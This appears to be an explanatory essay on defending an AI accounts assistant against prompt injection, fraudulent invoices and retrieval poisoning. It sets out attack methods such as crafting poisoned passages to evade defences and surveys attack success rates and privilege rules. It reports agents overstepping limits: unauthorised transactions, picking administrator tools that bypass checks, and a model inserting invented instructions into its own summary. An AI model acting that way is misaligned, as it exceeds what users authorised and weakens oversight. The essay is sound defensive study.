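Stripping invisible text is only a partial defence. There are many ways to hide text, and a rule that detects white letters will miss letters behind an image. Some invisible content is also useful, such as image descriptions for blind readers on web pages or collapsed comments in a contract. A company that strips all of it loses information the assistant may need.

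More importantly, the instruction may be in plain view. A developer could have read every line of the AGENTS.md file from the Downloads folder without alarm. A sentence on page 14 of a supplier's terms and conditions isn't hidden either, but it is easy to miss. It would help reviewers to see the exact text the model will receive and, before an action, the exact account number or address it will use, although they may still approve something they have barely read.

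### False bank details

Suppose the accounts assistant has a well-isolated parser and a model that never follows instructions in documents. An invoice arrives from a supplier the company has used for years. It lists a real order and the right amount, because a thief has been reading the supplier's email. Only the account number is different. It contains no hidden text and nothing addressed to the model.

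A clerk asks the assistant to process the new invoices. The assistant matches this invoice to the order and finds that the account number differs from the one in the ledger. Suppliers sometimes change banks, and updating their records is one of the assistant's tasks, so it changes the bank details and schedules the payment.

Every check passes. The PDF opens safely and every field fits the schema. The account number has the right length and valid check digits because it belongs to a real account. The assistant's login has permission to change the record and pay this supplier, and the amount is within the order. The money would be lost, but the session log would show only permitted operations. The false number would also stay in the ledger and misdirect the next payment.

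The company can restrict the assistant's privileges so that it can propose a change of bank details but not make one, and can pay only into accounts already on record. This helps, but a clerk must still judge whether the new account number is correct, and may believe the invoice as readily as the assistant did. The exchange-rate feed has the same problem on a smaller scale. A rule can reject a rate that jumps by 20% overnight, but a rate that is wrong by half a per cent looks like normal daily movement.

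### Planted passages in a search index

The company might ask the assistant to look for supporting evidence before it accepts a new account number. Many systems can do this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds the best matches to the model's input. If outsiders can write to the collection, the thief may have planted that evidence. Researchers call this knowledge poisoning or retrieval poisoning. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the planted content can affect many queries and sessions because it stays in the collection.

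In the standard attack, PoisonedRAG, a planted passage must rank among the top results for the chosen question and lead the model to the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* reported success rates of 90% to 97% with five planted texts per question in a collection of millions, according to *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026). *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a reproduction by J. Lin, which found that the attack weakened as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. These results are hard to reconcile if collection size is the main factor, so the number of genuine passages competing for the same question probably matters more.

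Several defences look for groups of suspiciously similar passages or for conflicts between passages. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, designed an attack to get past them. For each test question, they chose a wrong answer and had a language model write a small set of passages supporting it. All but one argued directly for the wrong answer, each in a different style and with different support, so that they would not look like copies. The remaining passage raised a doubt about the evidence for the right answer and then described a later check that favoured the wrong one. It contained no instruction about which source to trust, so a filter that looks for instructions would find none.

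The researchers added the passages to two complete collections of Wikipedia text, which held 5,233,329 and 2,681,468 passages. They tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families in nine set-ups, one without a defence and eight with different defences. The attacker could not see the system's search results, its answers or what the defences removed. An attack counted as successful only if the response contained the wrong answer and left out the right one.

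The new attack matched or beat earlier ones in most configurations. Its largest gains were against the defences that look for clusters and conflicts, so spotting repetition gives less protection than it seems to. The test favours the attacker by giving them the exact question and the correct answer. That assumption is generous for general company knowledge but quite realistic for a supplier's bank account, since anyone can guess that the assistant will ask for the account number, and an old invoice shows the correct one. There may also be only one or two genuine documents to contradict the planted ones.

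Fact-checking doesn't catch everything either. *Factual Yet One-Sided* observes that fact-checking and comparisons between documents work only if the hostile text contains a verifiable error. A competitor could fill an index with true complaints about a supplier and leave out everything favourable, so each passage would pass these checks.

### Confirmation from outside the system

The accounts assistant lacks a source that the thief could not have tampered with. A second email from the supplier does not help if the thief controls the mailbox, and neither does a phone call to the number on the invoice. A clerk should call a number that was in the company's records before the request arrived and read out the new account number to someone at the supplier. Some banks also check whether the name on an account matches the payee, but this does not catch a thief who has opened an account in a similar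 name.

The assistant must not be able to supply the confirmation itself, so the ledger should accept it only under the clerk's own login. Otherwise, a false statement in an email or in the assistant's memory may be enough to make the assistant tick the box marked "confirmed by phone". Calling about every invoice would be too slow, so the company can reserve calls for new suppliers and changed bank details, where one false entry can redirect every later payment.

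| Payload | What it acts on | What least privilege limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted document, web page or data file | The parser, preview or loader that opens it | The files, credentials and network addresses the program can reach | Crashes, wrong or missing text, and flaws in the isolation itself |
| Instructions, hidden or visible | The model | The operations the model can call and the records they reach | Misuse of operations the task needs, and misleading answers |
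| False bank details on an invoice | The ledger and the payments that rely on it | Who can change bank details, and how much the assistant can pay | A permitted payment to the wrong account, unless someone confirms the number independently |
| Planted passages | The search index and the answers drawn from it | Who can add documents, and which collections the assistant can search | False or one-sided text from people who are allowed to contribute |

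## Why the component's own authority is the danger

A thief who emails the accounts assistant does not need a login to the ledger, because the assistant already has one. The email only has to influence how the assistant uses it. Programmers encountered this problem long before language models, on a system where the hostile input was a single file name.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the case, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

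Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept a file in SYSX with statistics on which language features people used. So that it could update this file, the staff gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX, which also contained the billing records.

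One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy asks who was to blame and finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could not refuse to write to all other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there, and it could not refuse to write to anything in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to it. A rule protecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and the compiler would have needed an update whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written but became wrong when the staff granted the licence.

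The compiler had the customer's authority, which was meant for the debugging file, and the licence, which was meant for the statistics file. It had no way to indicate which of the two it was using, so the operating system accepted the licence for a file that the customer had chosen. This is why Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy.

Tymshare added an operation that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some programs soon needed more than two, and permissions covered more than access to files. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

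### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". It compares this to a world of doors without keys, in which a door opens only for people deemed worthy. The Unix operating system controls access to files this way. A program names the file it wants but presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

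The accounts assistant's login to the ledger is ambient authority too, since it covers every request the assistant makes.

A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder permission to use it. Under Hardy's solution, the compiler would have held a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have supplied another for the debugging file instead of a name. A customer without access to the billing records could not have supplied one for that file, even if the customer knew its name. Hardy's company built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle. He had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage, but his systems were usually smaller than conventional ones because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms.

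Capabilities don't make confusion impossible. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that tries all its capabilities until one works is still at risk, so it has to keep track of what each one is for. This is easy for a compiler, because a programmer can write one line that always uses the statistics capability for statistics. But a language model decides how to use its permissions by reading text, and outsiders may have written some of that text.

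Suppose a clerk gives the accounts assistant capabilities to pay two specific invoices, the second only after the goods arrive. A hostile email can no longer make the assistant pay a stranger, but might trick it into paying the second invoice early. Capabilities reduce the authority the model can misuse, but they don't ensure that it uses the remaining authority properly. Recent agent designs that use capabilities therefore leave enforcement to ordinary program code.

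### The argument for restricting privileges

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Outsiders can write to the model's input.
2. The model cannot reliably tell instructions from data.
3. The system carries out the model's requests with its owner's authority.
4. In the worst case, therefore, an outsider has the use of the system's tools.

A company can do little to stop outsiders from writing to the input, since an assistant that processes supplier invoices has to read what suppliers send. It also has little influence over the model's judgement unless it trains its own model. But it does decide what authority the assistant gets, so limiting that authority is the natural way to intervene, even for an owner who thinks highly of the model.

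David C of the National Cyber Security Centre makes the same argument in Hardy's terms, calling a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, as they can fix SQL injection, but he argues that with a language model they can only make attacks less likely or less damaging.

He advises assuming that an attacker who succeeds with an injection could do as much as one with direct access to the model's tools. He also endorses the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

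He also worries about timing. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few sites had protection. It took a decade of break-ins to produce better defaults. Organisations are now putting language models into most of their applications, and he thinks a similar wave of breaches may follow.

An outsider working through the model can do at most as much damage as someone with direct access to its tools, and may do less. The outsider may get only one message and often cannot see the result, and the model may refuse an operation that looks plainly harmful. Still, the ServiceNow demonstration came close to the limit when text in a ticket got an agent to give a user the administrator role.

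The premise that a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data is the one most open to dispute, partly because "reliably" can mean either "without fail" or "with few failures". David C's point about next-token prediction shows that the model offers no guarantee, but not how often it fails. Imperfect protection can be good enough where little is at stake. If models now fail rarely enough, an owner could accept the risk and leave the component's privileges unchanged.

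### Training, labels and detectors

Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions over anything in the material the models read. Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned its Gemini models on scenarios in which an automated attacker had planted instructions meant to obtain sensitive information. Gemini learned to ignore those instructions and continue with the user's request.

SecurityWeek reports on a type of attack that tries many wordings on the model, discards those that fail and refines the promising ones. In an email scenario, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and still succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old.

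A simpler method is for the developer to label outside text as data, for instance by putting it between XML tags. David C cites Microsoft research that found marking makes injection harder. However, an attacker who guesses what the label looks like can try to imitate it.

Detectors look for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Google runs classifiers over incoming content and adds other protections, such as removing suspicious links and asking the user to confirm actions. Anthropic uses what it calls probes to inspect tool results. In some of its products, an "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the two separately, because the probes check data coming in and the classifier checks actions going out. That reasoning is weaker for a system like the accounts assistant, where a fraudulent payment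 looks much like a normal one.

### AgentDojo and attackers who adapt

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a test environment for these defences, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers, and describes four groups of tasks, covering banking, travel, general office work and the messaging service Slack. Each run pairs a user's legitimate request with a task that the attacker wants done, and the agent works on the user's request with simulated tools.

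The scoring is based on the tool calls the agent made and the state of the simulated environment afterwards. For example, a run might pair a request to pay a bill with a hidden instruction to send money elsewhere. If the money was sent there, the attack succeeded, even if the agent tells the user that it ignored a suspicious message.

*AgentDojo* describes the attacks it used in 2024 as relatively simple. Such tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic says its Claude models score so close to the maximum on most public prompt injection benchmarks that the tests can't distinguish between them. OpenAI has dropped two of its older tests for the same reason.

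A defence's score against known attacks may not predict how well it will stop new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, can get past published defences against prompt injection. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have reported tests that use adaptive or automated attackers, and their newest models do far better than earlier ones.

### Success rates in the 2026 system cards

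A system card is a developer's published report on how it tested a model. The table gives the main results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The security company Gray Swan supplied the automated attacker, Shade, and ran the competitions that produced the attacks in the last two rows. The Claude figures are for the model with extended thinking on.

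| Model and setting | Who or what attacked | Attempts allowed | Success without extra safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, coding, 40 scenarios | Shade | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | Shade | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
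| Claude Opus 5, web browser, 129 scenarios | Professional testers | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | No successes |
| Claude Opus 5, mixed tasks, 1,130 attacks | Competition entrants | 15 | 2.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks, 1,810 attacks | Competition entrants | 15 | Not reported | 8.5% chance of at least one success |

The browser result is the best evidence against the premise. The Decoder's headline is *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Anthropic's tests also favor the attacker in some ways, because real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be noticed.

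However, zero failures in 129 scenarios is still statistically compatible with failures in about 2% of similar ones. The result also comes from Opus 5 running inside Anthropic's own Claude Cowork product with auto mode on, so a company that connects the model to its own plug-ins may not have the same protection.

VentureBeat reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose card came out in February 2026, also had zero failures, in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Opus 4.8, a later model, failed on 7.03% of Shade's attempts in the coding test in the table. The model may have become weaker or the attacker stronger, but either way the earlier zero was a poor guide to the next test. The attacker in that coding test had also been tuned on older models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5, so one tuned to Opus 5 itself might do better.

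Attack success rates vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported, from the Opus 4.6 system card, that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. With 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat later found roughly tenfold differences between settings for Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's internal test also shows a large gain. Resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, to 99.79% for Astra, so the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so Gray Swan's outside test is stronger evidence. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

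Another of OpenAI's tests put hostile instructions on a simulated message board that an agent could find during a browsing task. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, despite its 3.77% failure rate in the main injection test. Astra never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't estimate how often the model would fail in normal use. But it shows that a model's failure rate can be much higher when the instructions appear somewhere unusual.

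The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra are not directly comparable because the two tests used different attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, which suggests that Astra faced the harder test. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without them.

Google has published less. According to VentureBeat, Google's card for Gemini 3 gives no absolute success rates. Anthropic includes Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Gray Swan comparison in its own card, but warns that the model's result is not directly comparable because the entrants had used it to develop their attacks.

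### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 0.5% per attempt, that chance passes 50% at the 139th attempt and reaches about 99.3% after 1,000.

The system cards show that real attempts are not independent. In the test where Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, about 15 of Shade's 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, Shade would have succeeded in about nine scenarios. In the coding test, Shade succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, while the same calculation predicts about 27.

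An older model shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

Successful attacks cluster in set-ups that have a weak point, where one of the first few attempts may succeed. Other set-ups resist almost everything and may withstand thousands of attempts. A company generally can't tell which kind it has.

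Attempts are also linked because an attacker who can see what failed can improve the next message, and wording that works on one assistant may work on every other assistant with the same set-up. David C recommends logging failed tool calls and responding to them, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack and the failures may reveal it.

An attacker can avoid some of that attention by emailing 1,000 companies once each. If each email has a 0.5% chance of success, the campaign will catch an average of five victims, even if the attempts aren't independent. For example, if the companies all use the same set-up, most campaigns may catch nobody while a few catch hundreds.

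### What better models change

A better model makes each attack less likely to succeed. If, for example, an assistant only summarises public web pages for a person to read, and can't send anything or open private files, a failure rate like that of Opus 5 may be low enough without further restrictions.

The damage from a successful attack depends on the assistant's authority, which a better model does not reduce. Suppose the accounts assistant faces 20 serious attempts a year, each with a 0.2% chance of success, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 in the Gray Swan test. If a success costs $500,000, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. A model that fails half as often would reduce this to $10,000. Capping the loss from each success at $5,000 would reduce it to $200.

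These amounts are invented, but the company can choose the limit and test it by trying to exceed it. It has no comparable way to test how the model will respond to an attack that nobody has written yet.

Owners may also offset a model's improved reliability by giving it more authority. If a new model fails a tenth as often and the company raises the payment limit tenfold in response, the expected loss is unchanged.

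Injection tests also don't check for false data, so even a model with a perfect score could pay an invoice that lists a thief's account number.

A model can also misuse its authority by mistake. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. The rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8%, or 4.3% when the model had the default user instructions on seeking confirmation. OpenAI designed these tasks to be difficult, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower. But an assistant that confuses two suppliers with similar names can lose money without an attacker, and a payment limit caps that loss too.

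## How privileges should depend on whose text is being read

The accounts assistant must sometimes be able to schedule payments, but it should not have that privilege while it is reading an email from a stranger. Its owner therefore has to decide when the assistant holds each privilege, as well as which privileges it holds.

### Fixed, per-task and source-dependent privileges

"Least privilege" can mean three things here. The first is fixed privileges, which the owner grants when installing the component. The accounts assistant would always have access to all five of its operations, because each is necessary for some task. This still keeps it out of the payroll, but any email it reads can trigger any of the five operations.

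Per-task privileges depend on the user's request. If a clerk asked about a past payment, the assistant could only search the ledger. This is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by least privilege, but it doesn't help when the task itself needs a dangerous operation. If the clerk asked the assistant to process new invoices, the assistant would need permission to make payments, and would have that permission while reading a hostile invoice.

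Source-dependent privileges also change with the text in the model's input. An assistant asked to pay an invoice, for example, loses the ability to pay when it opens the invoice. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre takes this rule from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. In their version, a model that processes information from some party has only that party's privileges. David C applies it to email, arguing that a model that reads messages from random outsiders shouldn't have access to privileged tools, because nobody would give those outsiders access.

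With several parties, the rule becomes an intersection:

E = T ∩ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

E is the set of privileges the system may use at that moment, and T is the set the task needs. There is one P for each party whose text is in the input, and it is the set of privileges that party would have if it dealt with the company's systems directly. The clerk is one of these parties, so the assistant can never do more than the clerk could.

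The security consultancy NCC Group reaches nearly the same rule from its work testing AI applications. Its *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* advises developers to treat a model as the agent of any attacker who may have written part of its input, and to trust it no more than they trust the author of its least trusted source. It describes changing a model's capabilities at runtime as a primary control, not an extra layer.

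Limiting the model to the privileges of the least trusted party whose text it has read works if the parties can be ranked by trust, but often they can't. Suppose supplier A may ask only about A's invoices and supplier B only about B's. Neither is less trusted than the other, so a model that has read emails from both should have only the privileges they share. It then can't access either supplier's invoices, which is right because otherwise A could use an email to ask for B's prices.

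The ServiceNow demonstration would have failed under this rule, because the agents would have had only the rights of the low-privileged user who wrote the ticket.

The rule depends on provenance. If the software can't tell who wrote a passage, it has to assume that anyone could have.

### What survives after the assistant reads an invoice

To apply the formula, the company has to decide which privileges a supplier itself has. It can do this by imagining a website where suppliers log in. A supplier could check the status of its own invoices there and request a change of bank details, but it could not approve that change or pay itself.

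The table applies the rule to the accounts assistant, for a clerk who may use all five operations. "Yes" means the operation is available if the task needs it. Drafting is always available because a draft goes only to the clerk.

| Text in the input besides the clerk's request | Search the ledger | Draft an email | Send an email | Change bank details | Schedule a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
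| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exchange rates that code has checked are numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One supplier's email or invoice | That supplier's records | Yes | To that supplier only | No | No |
| Ledger rows containing one supplier's wording | That supplier's records | Yes | To that supplier only | No | No |
| Invoices from two suppliers | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Email from an unknown sender | No | Yes | No | No | No |

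After the assistant has read one supplier's invoice, it can still match the invoice to an order, write to that supplier about a missing detail and prepare a payment for someone else to make. It can't move money or edit the supplier's record. The rule applies whether the invoice contains a hidden instruction or just a thief's account number, so it also gives some protection against false data.

If the assistant processes a batch of invoices in one session, it can no longer search the ledger by the time it reaches the second supplier's invoice, so the company should start a new session for each invoice.

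Searching the ledger can also trigger the reduction, because some payment references came from suppliers. If a clerk asks a harmless question about an old invoice, the search could bring a supplier's wording into the input, and the assistant would lose its ability to pay. The company can largely avoid this by having the search return only amounts, dates and a paid or unpaid flag unless the clerk needs more.

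The table is stricter than it has to be in one respect. An owner could reasonably allow a full search of the ledger if the assistant can't send or change anything for the rest of the session, because then only the clerk sees the result and the supplier learns nothing.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two better-known rules do not require a list of each party's rights. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an external communication channel that could carry data out in one system. An attacker can trick a system with all three into finding the private data and sending it out. Willison thinks the only safe course for people who combine tools themselves is to avoid this combination entirely.

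Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this and on a similarly named rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until AI systems can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things within a session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. If it needs all three and can't start a new session with an empty context, it should run only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

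Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer can let the assistant read email only from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or let it send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A research agent that browses the open web could run in an isolated browser without the user's logins. For a coding agent with access to live systems, Meta suggests filtering the data it reads by author.

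The rules differ most where an attacker can do harm without seeing confidential data, for example by getting an agent to delete a folder or pay a false invoice. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *Prompt injection* that his trifecta covers only data theft, and welcomes Meta's addition of "change state" for that reason.

He then noticed that Meta's diagram labelled the overlap of A and C "safe", although an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not just private data, so an agent without B may write and communicate freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

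| Design | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Source-dependent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads outside email and the ledger, can email anyone | Forbids it | Requires supervision | Blocks email to anyone but the supplier |
| Reads outside email, can delete shared files, sees nothing confidential | Does not cover it | Requires supervision if the files matter | Blocks the deletion |
| Reads invoices and pays them, sees nothing confidential | Does not cover it | Requires supervision | Blocks the payment |
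| Reads outside email and the ledger, can only answer the clerk | Allows it | Allows it | Limits the search to that supplier's records |
| Reads only what the clerk types, can do everything | Allows it | Allows it | Allows what the task needs |

Ayzenberg's reply settles the cases of payment and deletion, but it makes the Rule of Two depend on what the owner counts as sensitive. The owner might not think to count a folder of draft contracts until an agent deletes it. Under the source-dependent rule, the question is whether the person who wrote the email could delete the folder, which is usually easier to answer.

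The Rule of Two is easier to check because a reviewer only has to answer three yes-or-no questions about each session. Meta calls it a supplement to least privilege rather than a substitute. An agent with two of the properties can still have far more access than it needs, and an agent with properties A and B can still give the user false information.

An assistant's memory between sessions matters when applying the Rule of Two. Suppose the accounts assistant reads email and the ledger in one session, and the only action it can take is saving notes. In the next session, it reads no email but can make payments. Each session seems to have only two of the rule's properties, but a false note from the first can influence a payment in the second. The owner has to either count saving a note as a change of state or treat saved notes as untrustworthy input in later sessions.

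### Plug-ins that are acceptable alone

Companies tend to approve plug-ins one at a time. Suppose that in March a company gives its assistant a plug-in that reads the supplier mailbox. The worst a hostile email can do is mislead the clerk using the assistant. In April the company adds a plug-in that searches the ledger, and the clerk is still the only person who sees the results. In May it adds a plug-in that sends email, which looks harmless because clerks send emails all day. Now a stranger's email can get the assistant to search the ledger and send out what it finds.

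The reviewer in May could have examined the sending plug-in thoroughly and found nothing wrong with it. If the thief wants money instead of data, two plug-ins are enough: one to read the mailbox and one to change bank details.

Willison criticises MCP because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources in this way. He says vendors promptly fixed nearly all the data-theft flaws that researchers had demonstrated in their products, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Vendors can't do that for combinations that users put together. A single plug-in can also have all three parts of the trifecta. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public issues filed by anyone, access private repositories and create pull requests that exposed private data.

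Ten plug-ins make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, too many for a person to review. The owner can instead record whether each plug-in brings in outside text, whether it reaches anything sensitive, and whether it changes or sends anything. Software can then combine the records for all the plug-ins in a session and block the session if it has all three properties. Meta proposes that each tool come with a declaration of these properties, so that the developer's policy can determine whether a call succeeds, fails or needs approval. The owner should still check the declarations, since the maker of a ledger plug-in may not know that suppliers wrote half the text in the ledger.

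### Sessions that never become clean

When an assistant has only the privileges allowed for every party whose text is in the model's input, adding another party's text can only reduce them. If a clerk has the assistant read an invoice early in the morning, the assistant can't make payments for the rest of that session, because the invoice stays in the model's input. By lunchtime, it may have read text from six suppliers and be able to do little except write drafts.

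The owner can start a new session, but the assistant then forgets what it learned in the old one. Willison (2025) quoted a passage on his blog that describes this choice between losing all the context and keeping the contamination.

The order of the work can help. A clerk can have the assistant schedule payments that staff have already approved before letting it open the mail. Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session. An agent can browse the internet without access to internal systems, then turn off its ability to communicate before opening those systems. It then has untrustworthy text and private data but cannot send anything, and it must not regain that ability later in the session.

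### Summaries of untrusted text

If the model summarises an old session to start a new one, a supplier's email in the old session can influence the summary. NCC Group describes a product review written to make a model include an injected instruction in its own summary, which then poisons the rest of the conversation. NCC Group concludes that a second model reading the first model's output deserves no more trust than the first, and that such output must never reach a model that can perform sensitive operations.

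For the accounts assistant, a summary of a supplier's email still counts as the supplier's text. A sentence in that summary such as "the clerk has approved the new account" is not evidence that the clerk approved it.

Many agents automatically summarise their own history when it becomes too long, a step called compaction. Willison (2026) discussed an OpenAI report about a model that had added invented instructions to its own summary during training, including one to defend human art against attempts to sanitise it. OpenAI saw no effect on the model's behaviour and said this happened extremely rarely, in a training run separate from the one for the final Astra model. No outsider had written those instructions, so a rule based only on who supplied the text would not have reduced the agent's privileges. An owner may want to treat every automatic summary as untrusted for this reason too, though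 that would restrict long sessions even more.

A number that ordinary code has checked can cross into the new session without carrying an instruction, though it may still be wrong.

### Requests that depend on an outsider's message

Sometimes the user wants the assistant to do what an outsider asks. For example, a clerk writes, "Pay the invoice that came in this morning", and the amount appears only in the invoice. The rule forbids the payment because the supplier who sent the invoice isn't authorized to make one.

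For a routine invoice, the company can let the invoice start the payment process but not determine who gets paid. The assistant passes on the order number, and ordinary program code looks up the agreed price and the account in the ledger. The code makes the payment only if everything matches. A false order number could still lead to a wrong payment, but only to a real supplier for a real order.

A change of bank details is harder because the new account number appears only in the supplier's message. No arrangement of sessions can provide an independent copy, so a clerk still has to phone the supplier.

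Whether the clerk's request authorises the payment depends on what the clerk wrote. If the request names the supplier, the amount and the account, those details are the clerk's own text and the clerk's privileges apply. If it says "do whatever the email asks", the supplier still decides what happens, and the clerk may not have read the whole email. In that case, the software should treat the payment details in the email as the supplier's text.

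### The cost in usefulness

Companies connect assistants to mailboxes to have them act on the mail, so a rule that removes the power to act when mail arrives seems to defeat the purpose. The same problem arises when a programmer working on private code wants the agent to search a public bug tracker for a known fault, which exposes the agent to anything strangers have written there. Meta admits that the Rule of Two fits some popular uses badly, such as background processes where stopping for approval would be disruptive.

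One option is to remove only the capability that makes the combination dangerous. Willison (2026) argues that outbound communication is usually the easiest to restrict. He praised OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026 and limits the network requests through which ChatGPT could leak data. Even in this mode, hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the mode is not meant for everyone and removes some functionality, which he considers worthwhile for people at higher risk.

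That reply is good for an assistant that does research but weaker for one that pays invoices, because the dangerous action is the job it was given. The argument for the rule there is that most of the work comes before the payment. The assistant can still read the invoice, find the order, notice a discrepancy and draft the query, and the clerk or a short program then makes the transfer. How much time this saves will depend on how many invoices are routine.

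Another approach is to leave the agent's privileges unchanged and stop the attacks instead. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which includes a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, the default in most Claude Code plans. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested it with 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to Willison, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

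Willison would like to believe it but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could recognise a malicious package that a project's instructions present as an ordinary step before running the tests. In another of Anthropic's own tests, auto mode would have missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands. Seeing no successful attacks in 72 scenarios is also statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in about 4% of similar ones.

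That may well be good enough for a programmer whose code is public and whose agent holds no valuable keys, but not for a company whose system can empty a bank account. The company can instead block one operation after the system reads outside mail, and it will know exactly what it has given up.

### Agents that choose between broad and narrow tools

An owner who keeps the full set of tools available has to rely on the agent to pick the least powerful one that will do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents do this when no attacker is involved.

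The 544 simulated scenarios cover eight fields, including databases, healthcare and education. Each gives an agent a user's request and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two language models and then two human reviewers checked that any of the six tools could complete the task alone, so an agent that chose a higher-privilege tool could have used a lower-privilege one instead.

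The researchers also made the first call to each narrow tool fail with a temporary error unrelated to permissions. A second call worked, while the high-privilege tools worked on the first. An agent had up to five turns, and the researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all three narrow ones.

Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

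The errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only five scenarios, but it turned to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two. In one example, a user asked an agent running a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to enrol a student in a biology course. The normal enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, so the agent used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment checks, although two other normal tools were available.

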